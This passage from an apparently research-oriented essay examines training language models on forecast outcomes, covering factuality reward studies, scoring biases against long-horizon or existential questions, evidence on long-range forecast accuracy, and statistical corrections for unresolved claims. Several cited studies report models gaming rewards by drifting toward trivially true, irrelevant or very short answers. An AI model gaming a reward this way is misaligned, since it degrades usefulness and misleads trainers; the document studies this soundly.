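| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

When the reward was precision alone, the answers became more accurate and included more supported facts, but GPT-4o judged them less helpful. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims made them still more accurate but even less helpful, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this problem.

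Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision makes answers shorter, yet in this test the number of supported claims rose. This may be because their formula divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one claim therefore scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, while one with 50 claims, all supported, scores 0.98. The number of supported claims did fall at an earlier stage, from 23.5 to 17.5, when the model learned to imitate whichever of ten answers had the highest precision.

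Answers shortened more when the reward was stricter. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. If each claim has an independent 0.9 chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with ten passes only 35%, so this reward strongly favors writing less. The share of fully supported answers from a small Qwen model rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and from 19.4 to 8.6 in a second model. The Qwen model's answers also covered less of what the questions called for, scoring 33% instead of 46% on a checklist-based measure.

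Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model only for claims that another model judged likely to be true. On one test, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, while recall, a measure of how many relevant facts the answers included, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other tests, recall rose slightly. Also rewarding the model for covering a checklist of facts brought recall on the first test to 0.681 and precision to 0.552.

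Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reward makes answers more complete but also wordier, with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, these answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. When the researchers also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate was 68.0%.

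Fact-checking programs also have what amounts to a default score. The precision reward counts a true claim as false if the search finds no support for it, much like a harsh default for unresolved claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a lenient default. The reward was 1 unless a program found something in the answer that contradicted the documents, so a claim the documents didn't mention did not lower the reward.

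In a comparison of the two rewards, a Qwen model trained with the precision reward drifted towards "high-level, trivially true statements", and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the lenient reward, the helpfulness score barely changed, at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Claims without support therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography, although the default-score argument might have predicted many claims that nobody could contradict. Biographies consist mostly of checkable facts, which may have left little room for vagueness.

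The KL penalty also helped. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened it, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers, but the answers stayed informative when they tripled it. This fits the economists' prediction that a weaker incentive on the measured task does less damage to other tasks.

Other results show that drift isn't inevitable. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which draws its reward from signals inside the model, tested whether training led the model to make fewer claims. The model averaged 63.6 claims per answer before training and 63.4 after. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Teaching a small model to abstain when unsure cut its score from 60.6 to 37.9, but reinforcement learning with a factuality reward left it almost unchanged, at 59.9.

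An independent check found smaller effects, both good and bad. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one Llama model with five published methods and found that none made it clearly more factual overall. One method achieved the highest precision by cutting the average biography from 27.6 claims to 0.6. That model was trained on one-word answers, so its brevity came partly from the examples rather than from a search for safe claims.

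Amatya and colleagues also tested the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They found that 36% of the biographies it produced contained filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims, and that the reward rose with the amount of filler. But 36% was at the bottom of the range for methods that gave long answers. The trained model averaged about 1.1 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On more general questions, the trained model averaged 4.4 and the untrained model 4.0. The reward clearly allows filler, but these figures don't show that training added much. The test used a tenth of the original amount of training, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

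*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a proposed remedy for trivial claims that resembles baseline scoring. Each sentence is checked against the question alone, without the source documents, and gets no credit if the question is enough to support it. Baseline scoring likewise gives no credit for predicting the sunrise when the reference forecast already expects it.

Together these studies make it plausible that a model will drift when it chooses its own claims, and they show that how it drifts depends on the reward. Rewarding precision alone tends to produce safe or irrelevant claims, all-or-nothing rewards can produce short answers, and rewarding coverage produces long ones.

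### Nobody has measured the change in horizon

No published experiment appears to have measured, before and after training on outcomes, how far ahead a model predicts when it can choose its own claims. The factuality studies can't settle this because they test biographical facts, which have no resolution date. The arithmetic is plausible, but whether outcome training makes models more short-term is still an open question.

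Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could ask a model for ten predictions on each of 100 subjects, then train three copies to write their own forecasts. Unresolved claims would score 0 for one copy and −0.25 for another, and would be left out of the third copy's training. Afterwards each copy would write predictions on the same 100 subjects. People who didn't know which copy had written a prediction would record its deadline, its stated probability and whether anyone could settle it. Only the training would need outcomes, so researchers wouldn't have to wait ten years to see whether ten-year predictions had become rarer. If the arithmetic is right, the copy whose unresolved claims scored 0 should write the vaguest and most distant predictions.

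Evidence from people is also limited. Most PredictionBook predictions with known outcomes were short-term even though no money was involved, but the figures don't show whether users' time horizons changed after they started scoring their predictions.

Question writers settle for what they can check, even when nobody is trying to game a score. For example, they ask about a country's freedom score instead of whether it will collapse. Someone interested in the progress of AI might ask when a program will play Angry Birds better than any human, because a yearly contest can provide the answer. But if few researchers care about the contest, the answer depends mostly on whether a capable team enters.

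### Questions on which an honest answer cannot pay

On some questions, the scoring rewards dishonest forecasts even when the forecaster can't choose the subject. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone before 2040. If it doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.05 gets a Brier penalty of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0 gets none. If it does happen, nobody will be left to score either forecast. The forecaster therefore does best by saying 0, even if they believe the chance is 50%.

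The chance that the claim resolves if it is true, r₁ in the earlier formula, is zero, so the best-scoring probability is zero whatever the real risk. A better default score can't help, because if the claim is true, no one will be left to apply it. For a forecaster who puts the risk at 5%, the penalty for an honest forecast is tiny, and people who care about the truth may accept it. For one who puts it at 50%, the penalty is 0.25 whenever anyone is left to keep score.

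Betting has the same flaw. A token that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, who would be dead when it paid out, so a low price is weak evidence that the risk is low. The problem also affects less extreme questions, since a forecasting site can't pay its users for predicting a war that destroys the site.

A model trained on outcomes would learn the same lesson without trying to win. All training data comes from a world where humanity survived, so every resolved question about human extinction has resolved no.

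## Does accuracy on short-term claims carry over to long-term ones?

Missing long-term labels would do less harm if skill at short-term forecasting carried over to the long term. Training a model on claims about next month's news could then improve its predictions about the next decade. This carryover is hard to test because testing it requires the long-term outcomes that trainers lack.

The way to test whether skill carries over is to compare trained models with untrained ones, or good forecasters with bad ones, on the same long-term questions. Lower accuracy at long horizons doesn't by itself show that skill fails to carry over, because the long-term questions may just be harder. Suppose training on one-month questions improves a model's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15 on new one-month questions, and from 0.24 to 0.22 on ten-year questions. The model is still less accurate on the ten-year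 questions, but some of the skill has carried over.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 were experts in related fields. The 172 questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century. One aim was to find out whether people who are accurate about the near future hold different views about the distant future.

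By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Language models got higher scores than expected on three standard tests, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

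The olympiad question, which asked what year AI would win gold, is an example of an early yes. If the systems had fallen short that summer, the cautious forecasters would have got no credit yet. The three language tests don't have this problem, because anyone can look up the best score on a given date whether or not it has risen. Their results agree with the olympiad result.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the current trend either.

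This is weak evidence that some skill carries over from months to years. Superforecasters earn that title by being accurate on short-term questions, and here they matched the specialists on questions up to about three years ahead. But they may have beaten the public mostly by expecting things to stay the same. Many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where always predicting no change also does well.

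### What a zero correlation can show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This result compares forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions with their opinions about 2100, since nobody knows the outcomes for 2100 yet. Suppose the best possible estimate of a risk is 5%. Three accurate forecasters say 4%, 5% and 6%, and three inaccurate ones say 1%, 5% and 9%. The accurate forecasters are closer to the best estimate, so their skill has carried over. But both groups average 5%, so the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero. A correlation would appear only if the inaccurate forecasters erred mostly in one direction. Even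 a strong correlation wouldn't prove that skill carries over, because the accurate forecasters might share a mistaken belief about the distant future.

The tournament's measure of short-term accuracy was also imprecise, because it used only 38 questions and some depended on the same developments. Anyone who expected rapid AI progress in 2022 would have scored better on all four AI questions, whatever their general skill. This noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when there is a real relationship.

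Given this result, people who disagree about the risk of extinction can't yet settle the matter by deferring to whoever has the best short-term record, and neither side can dismiss the other as bad forecasters. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their accuracy over horizons of up to eight years.

### Why long-range forecasts can score better

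On PredictionBook, predictions about the distant future had better Brier scores than predictions about the next year.

| Time until the outcome | Predictions | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| More than 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

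The last column gives the average Brier score these predictions would get if events happened exactly as often as the forecasters said. This expected score depends only on how confident the forecasts are. From the top row to the bottom, the Brier score improves by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020, so nearly all of the improvement comes from forecasters stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

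They could do this because more of the long-range questions were about unlikely events. If 40% of a set of questions resolve yes, always answering 0.4 gives a Brier score of 0.24. If only 10% do, always answering 0.1 gives 0.09, even though the forecaster knows no more about any individual question.

On 798 yes-or-no questions, the combined forecasts of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.151 when made less than a year before resolution and about 0.17 when made earlier. But across 1,374 questions from a March 2023 set, Brier scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the questions took to resolve.

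Comparing forecasts on the same question gives a more consistent answer because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. If forecasters give a candidate a 0.6 chance a year before an election and 0.9 in the last week, and the candidate wins, the early forecast scores 0.16 and the late one 0.01. On both sites, forecasts made further from resolution did slightly worse than other forecasts on the same question. Pooling PredictionBook's questions reverses this pattern because its long-range questions were easier to begin with. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

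Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question mainly shows that news makes forecasts more accurate. It doesn't show whether the people who forecast well in the final week had also forecast well a year earlier.

Neither site has much data on long horizons. As of March 2023, only eight Metaculus questions had resolved with a forecast made at least five years earlier, although the average question was due about 28 years after publication. A few very distant deadlines probably inflate that average.

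### When the outcome date sets the horizon

These analyses include only resolved questions, and they measure the horizon to the date the outcome arrived, not to the original deadline. A five-year prediction that comes true after three months therefore counts as a three-month prediction.

This can make short-range forecasts look bad and long-range ones look good. Take the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a five-year deadline and a 30% chance of yes, and a forecaster who correctly gives each a probability of 0.3 at the start. The 69 questions that resolve in the first year all resolve as yes, so the forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.49. Another 752 resolve in the fifth year, 52 as yes and 700 as no, and the score on those is 0.12. The forecasts are equally good throughout, but an analyst who sorted them by time to resolution would conclude that the forecaster is bad at short range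 and good at long range.

The same effect complicates a finding about calibration. On PredictionBook, events happened less often than forecasters predicted, especially over long periods. A correction fitted to half the predictions of the more active users would lower a forecast of 0.7 to 0.64 for horizons under a year and to 0.49 for horizons over five years. If that difference is real, a model that learned to correct itself on short-term claims would still be much too confident that distant events will happen. But the difference may come partly from how the analysis sorted the predictions. In the example, only 7% of the questions that resolved in the fifth year had the answer yes, although 0.3 was the right forecast for every one of them.

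PredictionBook also records when each prediction was due, so someone could check this by grouping the predictions by original deadline and keeping only those already due. The result would still describe only the predictions that users judged.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Records of older long-range forecasts conflict. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. It also cites a set of 18 forecasts, 13 of which proved right. Such figures depend heavily on which forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague wording is often a bigger problem for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. It quotes an easily checked forecast from 1980 that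 the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Population changes slowly, so it is also easier to predict than most things.

A better test starts with a fixed list of questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 every question had an outcome, whether or not the event had happened, so the results aren't skewed towards questions that resolved early because the answer was yes.

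The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate columns give the score from always using the share of events that happened as the forecast. No forecaster could have known that share in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
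| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts were more accurate than the non-experts at both five and 25 years, but the border experts had no advantage at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy fades more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. If so, short-term results would help show whom to trust on long-term claims.

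This is probably the best evidence that accuracy carries over, but it is thin. It covers only two subjects, and the nuclear results depend on three countries that became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The horizons also overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998 made yes the correct answer for all three deadlines set in 1997, so anyone who predicted the tests got credit three times. Some of the lasting advantage therefore comes from counting the same success more than once.

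The researchers also gave forecasters a chance to do well by choosing subjects on which change is uncommon but not extremely rare. They warn against sweeping conclusions. The participants spent only about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest tenth. As a result, 65% of their forecasts were zero.

Even a good 25-year record may not help with longer horizons. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the non-experts put it at 18%. The experts scored better because it didn't happen, but a single use before 2022 would have put the non-experts ahead. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so their records give no reason to move the estimate for 2097.

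Part of the skill of long-term forecasting is arithmetic. If the chance of an event in the next five years is 0.2 and the risk stays constant, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 over 25. Most people who started at 0.1 or higher raised their estimates by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. A language model could easily do the calculation, but this would turn accuracy about the next five years into accuracy about the next 25 only if the risk stays constant, and whether it will is itself a long-term claim.

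### Language models at different horizons

Language models, like people, are less accurate on the same question when they answer it longer before it resolves. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), three models searched for news and answered each question at several dates. Their accuracy was about 62–65% in the first third of the forecasting period and 77–80% on the day before resolution.

A model's advantage over a simple rule can also disappear at longer horizons. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on forecasting series of numbers from past values alone. Over short horizons, both models beat a rule that repeats the previous season's values. Over medium and long horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the rule, by 7.1% and 4.9%. Models built specifically for such series beat it at every horizon. Testing only short horizons would have wrongly suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was better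 than the rule in general.

Neither result shows what training on outcomes does. Chandak and colleagues come a little closer, because they split their test questions by the month in which they resolved, from May to August 2025. Scores gradually got worse from month to month, but the trained models stayed ahead of their untrained versions throughout. This is encouraging about how well the training ages. However, later questions came with later news, so the model wasn't forecasting any further ahead in August than in May. (The researchers' checks on questions with dates up to 2028 measured consistency, not accuracy.)

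Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results by horizon in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* They trained two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to research a company with search tools and then predict its share price. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong. Otherwise it scored up to 100, depending on how close the predicted change was to the real one. For example, predicting a 3% rise when the price rose 5% scored 75.

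Training raised the smaller model's average score from 24.0 to 47.0 and the larger one's from 27.4 to 54.7. "Short" in this study means 1 to 10 trading days and "long" means 21 to 126, or about one to six months. All the long horizons would fall in the top row of the PredictionBook table.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
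| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

Training probably improved the long-horizon forecasts too, although Guo and colleagues don't give separate short and long scores for their two models before training. The test had 232 short tasks and 164 long ones, so if the smaller model had already scored 43.7 on the long tasks, its overall average of 24.0 would mean it scored only about 10 on the short ones. That is unlikely, especially since its main fault was predicting changes that were too small, which should hurt long-term forecasts more because prices move further over longer periods.

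Even so, this isn't evidence that skill carried over from short horizons, because 1,832 of the models' 3,807 training tasks had long horizons. GLM-5.3 is a different model and may have been better at long tasks from the start, so its lead on them doesn't show that skill failed to carry over.

The study provides a rare direct measurement of the effect of selection. Every share price eventually has an outcome, but the researchers kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported what later happened. For the last test period, they also scored all 412 candidates, including the 282 they had left out. The larger model's score fell from 54.2 on the selected tasks to 35.2 on all candidates, and the smaller model's fell from 46.5 to 25.9. On the selected tasks, the smaller model slightly outscored a simple rule that assumes recent price trends will continue, but on all candidates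 the rule scored higher, at 28.3. These averages imply that on the excluded tasks alone, the smaller model scored about 16 and the rule about 22.

No published study appears to have trained a model only on short-term claims and then scored it on long-term ones. The stock data would allow this test now, because the outcomes are already known. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the 1,975 short tasks and another on an equal number drawn from all horizons, then compare both with the untrained model on every long-horizon candidate. If the copy trained on short tasks gained nearly as much as the other, skill would have carried over from two weeks to six months, though the test would not show whether it also carries over to ten years.

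## What can statistics recover from the claims that did resolve?

Statisticians can correct for missing outcomes in several ways. Each requires something besides the resolved claims, such as an assumption about why the other outcomes are missing or a fact from another source. A correction that relies on an assumption works only if the assumption holds for claims about the world.

### Weighting the claims that rarely resolve

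Inverse-probability weighting gives each resolved claim a weight of one divided by the probability that a claim of its kind resolves. If one in five claims of some kind resolves, each resolved claim counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar claims with no outcome.

Suppose a trainer collects 500 short-term claims, of which 90% resolve and 60% are true, and 500 long-term claims, of which 20% resolve and 20% are true. Within each group, true and false claims are equally likely to resolve.

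| Claims | Resolved | Resolved and true | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short-term | 450 | 270 | 1.11 | 500 | 300 |
| 500 long-term | 100 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 550 | 290 | | 1,000 | 400 |

Of the resolved claims, 52.7% are true. Weighting gives 40%, which is the correct share for all 1,000.

A model that can tell short-term claims from long-term ones doesn't need the weights. The weights matter more for averages, including test scores. If a model's Brier score is 0.15 on short-term claims and 0.25 on long-term ones, its average is 0.168 over the resolved claims but 0.20 over all the claims.

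Large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose only 1% of the long-term claims resolve, leaving five claims with a weight of 100 each. On average one of the five will be true, which gives the correct 40%. But there is a 33% chance that none will be true, which gives 30%, and a 20% chance that two will be, which gives 50%. A trainer could cap the weights at 20 to steady the estimate, but the estimate would then settle around 53%. Chang and Wiens point out that the variance grows as the smallest chance of getting a label approaches zero, and that strict rules about whom to test push that chance towards zero. A rule that claims must resolve within a day has the same effect.

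If no long-term claim resolved, the weight would be one divided by zero. The trainer would know that 60% of the short-term claims are true, but the share among all 1,000 claims could be anything from 30% to 80%.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers cases where selection depends only on recorded features, and combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of the long-term claims are true, when the real figure is 20%. After weighting, its predictions on the resolved long-term claims are 10 points too high on average, so the trainer subtracts 10 points from the estimate for all long-term claims. If the predictions are right, their average error is zero, so badly chosen weights do no harm. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust, because it is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct.

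Neither version helps when true and false claims of the same kind resolve at different rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims that look alike, 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones resolve. Because the claims look alike, every resolved claim gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 31% instead of 20%.

Chen and colleagues tested weighting on 10,459 home loan applications. They knew whether every borrower had repaid, so they could hide some outcomes based on a factor the model wasn't given. A model trained with weights was about as accurate as one trained with no correction.

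Weighting is suitable when claims go unresolved because of their subject, source or horizon, since a trainer can record all three. It can't remove the bias that arises when a resolver confirms events more easily than non-events.

### Why complete records are not enough

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections often fail under selective labels, even when the data include every relevant feature. The corrections rely on positivity, which means that every kind of defendant has some chance of being released. But judges decide whom to release by predicting the same outcome that the model is supposed to learn, so the defendants whom every judge considers dangerous all stay in jail. Reweighting the released defendants cannot make them represent this group.

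De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' own predictions where outcomes are missing. If there is less than a 5% chance that experts would make the decision that reveals the outcome, they use the experts' prediction as the label. They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers chose which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years.

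On the real data, the filled-in labels made little difference, probably because workers were rarely that certain to dismiss a report. The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers dismissed many more reports, always correctly. A model trained only on the investigated reports now did badly on the dismissed ones, but its scores on the investigated reports didn't reveal the problem.

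The remedy doesn't transfer well to claims about the world. A judge's decision to jail someone reveals what the judge expects to happen, but if a trainer leaves out a claim about 2036 because of its date, we can't use that choice to predict whether the claim is true.

### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a model for cases in which hidden factors affect both whether an outcome is observed and what it is. A standard use is the study of wages, which exist only for people who have jobs. The model has two equations:

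observed if a + u > 0

outcome = b + z

Here a and b depend on the recorded features, while u and z are hidden influences. The model assumes that u and z follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the hidden influences on resolution are unrelated to the outcome, and the resolved cases are a fair sample once we account for the features.

The analyst first estimates each claim's chance of resolving. Among resolved claims that had a 90% chance, the hidden push towards resolution, u, averages 0.2 standard deviations above the mean for all claims, compared with 1.4 among those that had a 20% chance. The analyst then adds this average as a variable when predicting the outcomes of the resolved claims. If claims that resolved despite a low estimated chance are true more often than their features suggest, ρ is positive, and the analyst lowers the estimate for the claims that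 didn't resolve.

Features that affect whether a claim resolves usually also affect whether it is true, which makes the two effects hard to separate. For example, a long horizon makes a claim less likely to resolve, and may also make it more or less likely to be true. Balachandar and colleagues explain that without further constraints, only the assumed shape of the distributions separates these effects. Nobody can check that shape for the unresolved claims. Models with yes-or-no outcomes are even harder to fit and may not recover the right values.

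Analysts therefore look for a variable that affects whether a claim resolves but not whether it is true. A random crash of the lookup program would qualify. Crashes don't change what happened in the world, so claims looked up during a crash should be true as often as the others. If the share of true claims among those that resolve differs between crash days and normal days, that is evidence that resolution is linked to truth.

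Few variables convincingly affect whether a claim resolves without also affecting whether it is true. A government shutdown stops agencies from publishing statistics, but it also puts people out of work, so it is no use for claims about employment. A storm can disable a weather station and also lower the temperature it would have recorded. The safest choice is a variable the trainer controls and sets at random, such as how long a program searches for each answer.

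A trainer who knows what share of all similar claims are true can correct the learned odds. In the example with 1,000 similar claims, 180 true and 400 false ones resolve. If another source shows that 20% of such claims are true, then only 20 of the 420 unresolved ones can be. That means 180 of 200 true claims resolved, compared with 400 of 800 false ones. True claims were therefore 1.8 times as likely to resolve, so the trainer can divide the learned odds that a claim is true by 1.8. No register lists every possible claim, but some kinds of claims have one. Company records, for instance, show what share of firms fail within ten years, although past rates may not hold for the next decade.

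Balachandar and colleagues prove that, in a version of Heckman's model, fixing one unknown quantity at its correct value never makes the estimates of the others less precise on average. They use the overall rate and the assumption that certain features affect who gets tested only through the patient's risk. A woman's height, for example, might affect her risk of cancer but shouldn't otherwise affect whether her doctor tests her.

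Without such a fact, an analyst can still ask how much a hidden factor could matter. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) derives limits on the bias that an unrecorded factor can cause in estimates of a treatment's effect. Similarly, a trainer might judge that true claims are between one and two times as likely to resolve as false ones. If 31% of the resolved claims are true, then between 18% and 31% of all claims are true. This range is only as reliable as the trainer's judgment, but anyone who disagrees can recalculate it with a different ratio.

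### How wide the range is without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski asked what we can learn from selected data if we assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims resolve and 420 of those are true. The share of all 1,000 claims that are true could then be anywhere from 42%, if all 400 unresolved claims are false, to 82%, if they are all true.

The range is always as wide as the share of missing claims, which is 40 points here. Collecting a hundred times as many claims from the same source would not narrow it. For *FutureWorld*'s daily questions, the range would be about 36 points wide. For claims about 2036, none of which has resolved, the range is 0% to 100%.

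Unresolved claims can leave much less uncertainty about the difference between two models' scores than about either score alone. Suppose an old and a new model give yes-or-no answers to the same 1,000 claims, and the new one makes 60 fewer errors on the 600 that resolved. If the models give the same answer to 370 of the 400 unresolved claims, those 370 can't affect the comparison. Even if the old model is right about the other 30, the new one still makes 30 fewer errors overall.

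Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the same idea to judge algorithms on their errors in two groups of people and on how equally they treat the groups. They assume that each missing outcome matches the existing algorithm's decision, which is the assumption most favorable to it. If the algorithm still falls short of the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

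Their proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and one measure of fairness. It also requires that every kind of case include some observed yeses and some observed noes. Questions with distant deadlines that have so far resolved only as yes would not meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues show that the data can determine any measure of error exactly under the two conditions that weighting needs: outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of a label.

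Trainers can also use bounds to decide which outcomes to look up. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of possible losses in the worst cases and ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of looking it up. In the comparison of two models, a trainer with time for only 30 lookups should choose the 30 claims on which the models disagree.

### Could strict and lenient resolvers help?

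Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while a strict one releases 700 of 1,000. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known. They count the 200 that the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed, which leaves 700 released. They then compare how many of those 700 failed to appear with the strict judge's record. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed.

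Chen and colleagues set out the conditions for using decision-makers in this way. The choice of decision-maker must affect a case's chance of getting a label, be unrelated to the case's hidden features, and have no effect on the value of any label the case gets. Random assignment satisfies the second condition. The third holds automatically for judges, because releasing a defendant only allows the outcome to happen.

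It doesn't hold automatically for the people and programs that resolve claims. One resolver may settle more claims than another because it accepts weaker evidence, and then some of its extra labels will be wrong, like the two that Bosse and colleagues' system invented. A trainer should therefore vary how hard resolvers look, such as how many sources they search or how many days they wait, but hold them all to the same standard of proof.

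Platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus are a poor substitute for judges because, although they differ in strictness, nobody assigns questions to them at random. They list different subjects, and their criteria may differ even for questions about the same event.

Resolvers within one training system are more promising. Suppose a trainer randomly assigns 1,000 claims from the same pool to each of two programs. One searches the news and resolves 600 claims, 280 of them true. The other searches official databases and also resolves 600, but only 80 are true. The first program's results put the share of true claims in the pool between 28% and 68%, and the second's put it between 8% and 48%. Apart from sampling error, the share must therefore be between 28% and 48%. Two programs that miss different kinds of claim narrow the range more than two that differ only in how many claims they resolve.

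Getting an exact answer requires a much stronger assumption, that the extra claims a more thorough program resolves are typical of all claims. Suppose a quick program resolves 500 of its 1,000 claims, 200 of them true, and a thorough one resolves 800 of its 1,000, 270 of them true. The thorough program resolved 300 more claims and found 70 more true ones, so the exact method estimates that 70 out of 300, or 23%, of all claims are true. But the thorough program has already confirmed 27% of its claims as true, so the assumption must be wrong.

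Chen and colleagues think this assumption is implausible in many applications. In their loan experiment, with ten simulated loan officers, the method based on ranges worked better than the exact one even when the assumption held. They suggest this is because the exact method divides one noisy estimate by another.

No published study appears to have used resolvers of claims in this way. Trying it on news questions would take few resources, but even the most thorough resolver can't settle a claim about 2036 today.

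### Learning from events that have not happened yet

Methods for censored data can use some claims while they are still open, because it is informative that an event hasn't happened so far.

The forecaster has to give a probability for every possible date of the event, not just one for the deadline. Let F(c) be the forecast probability that the event happens by date c, when the trainer collects the data. If the event has happened by then, the log score uses the forecast's probability density at the actual date. If the question is still open, the score uses 1 − F(c), the forecast probability that the event would not have happened by c.

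Of the earlier 1,000 questions with a five-year deadline, 69 resolve yes in the first year. A model that also learns from the 931 open questions estimates a 6.9% chance that an event happens in a year. If the risk stays constant, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.931⁵, or 30%, which is correct. This estimate is available four years before any question can resolve no.

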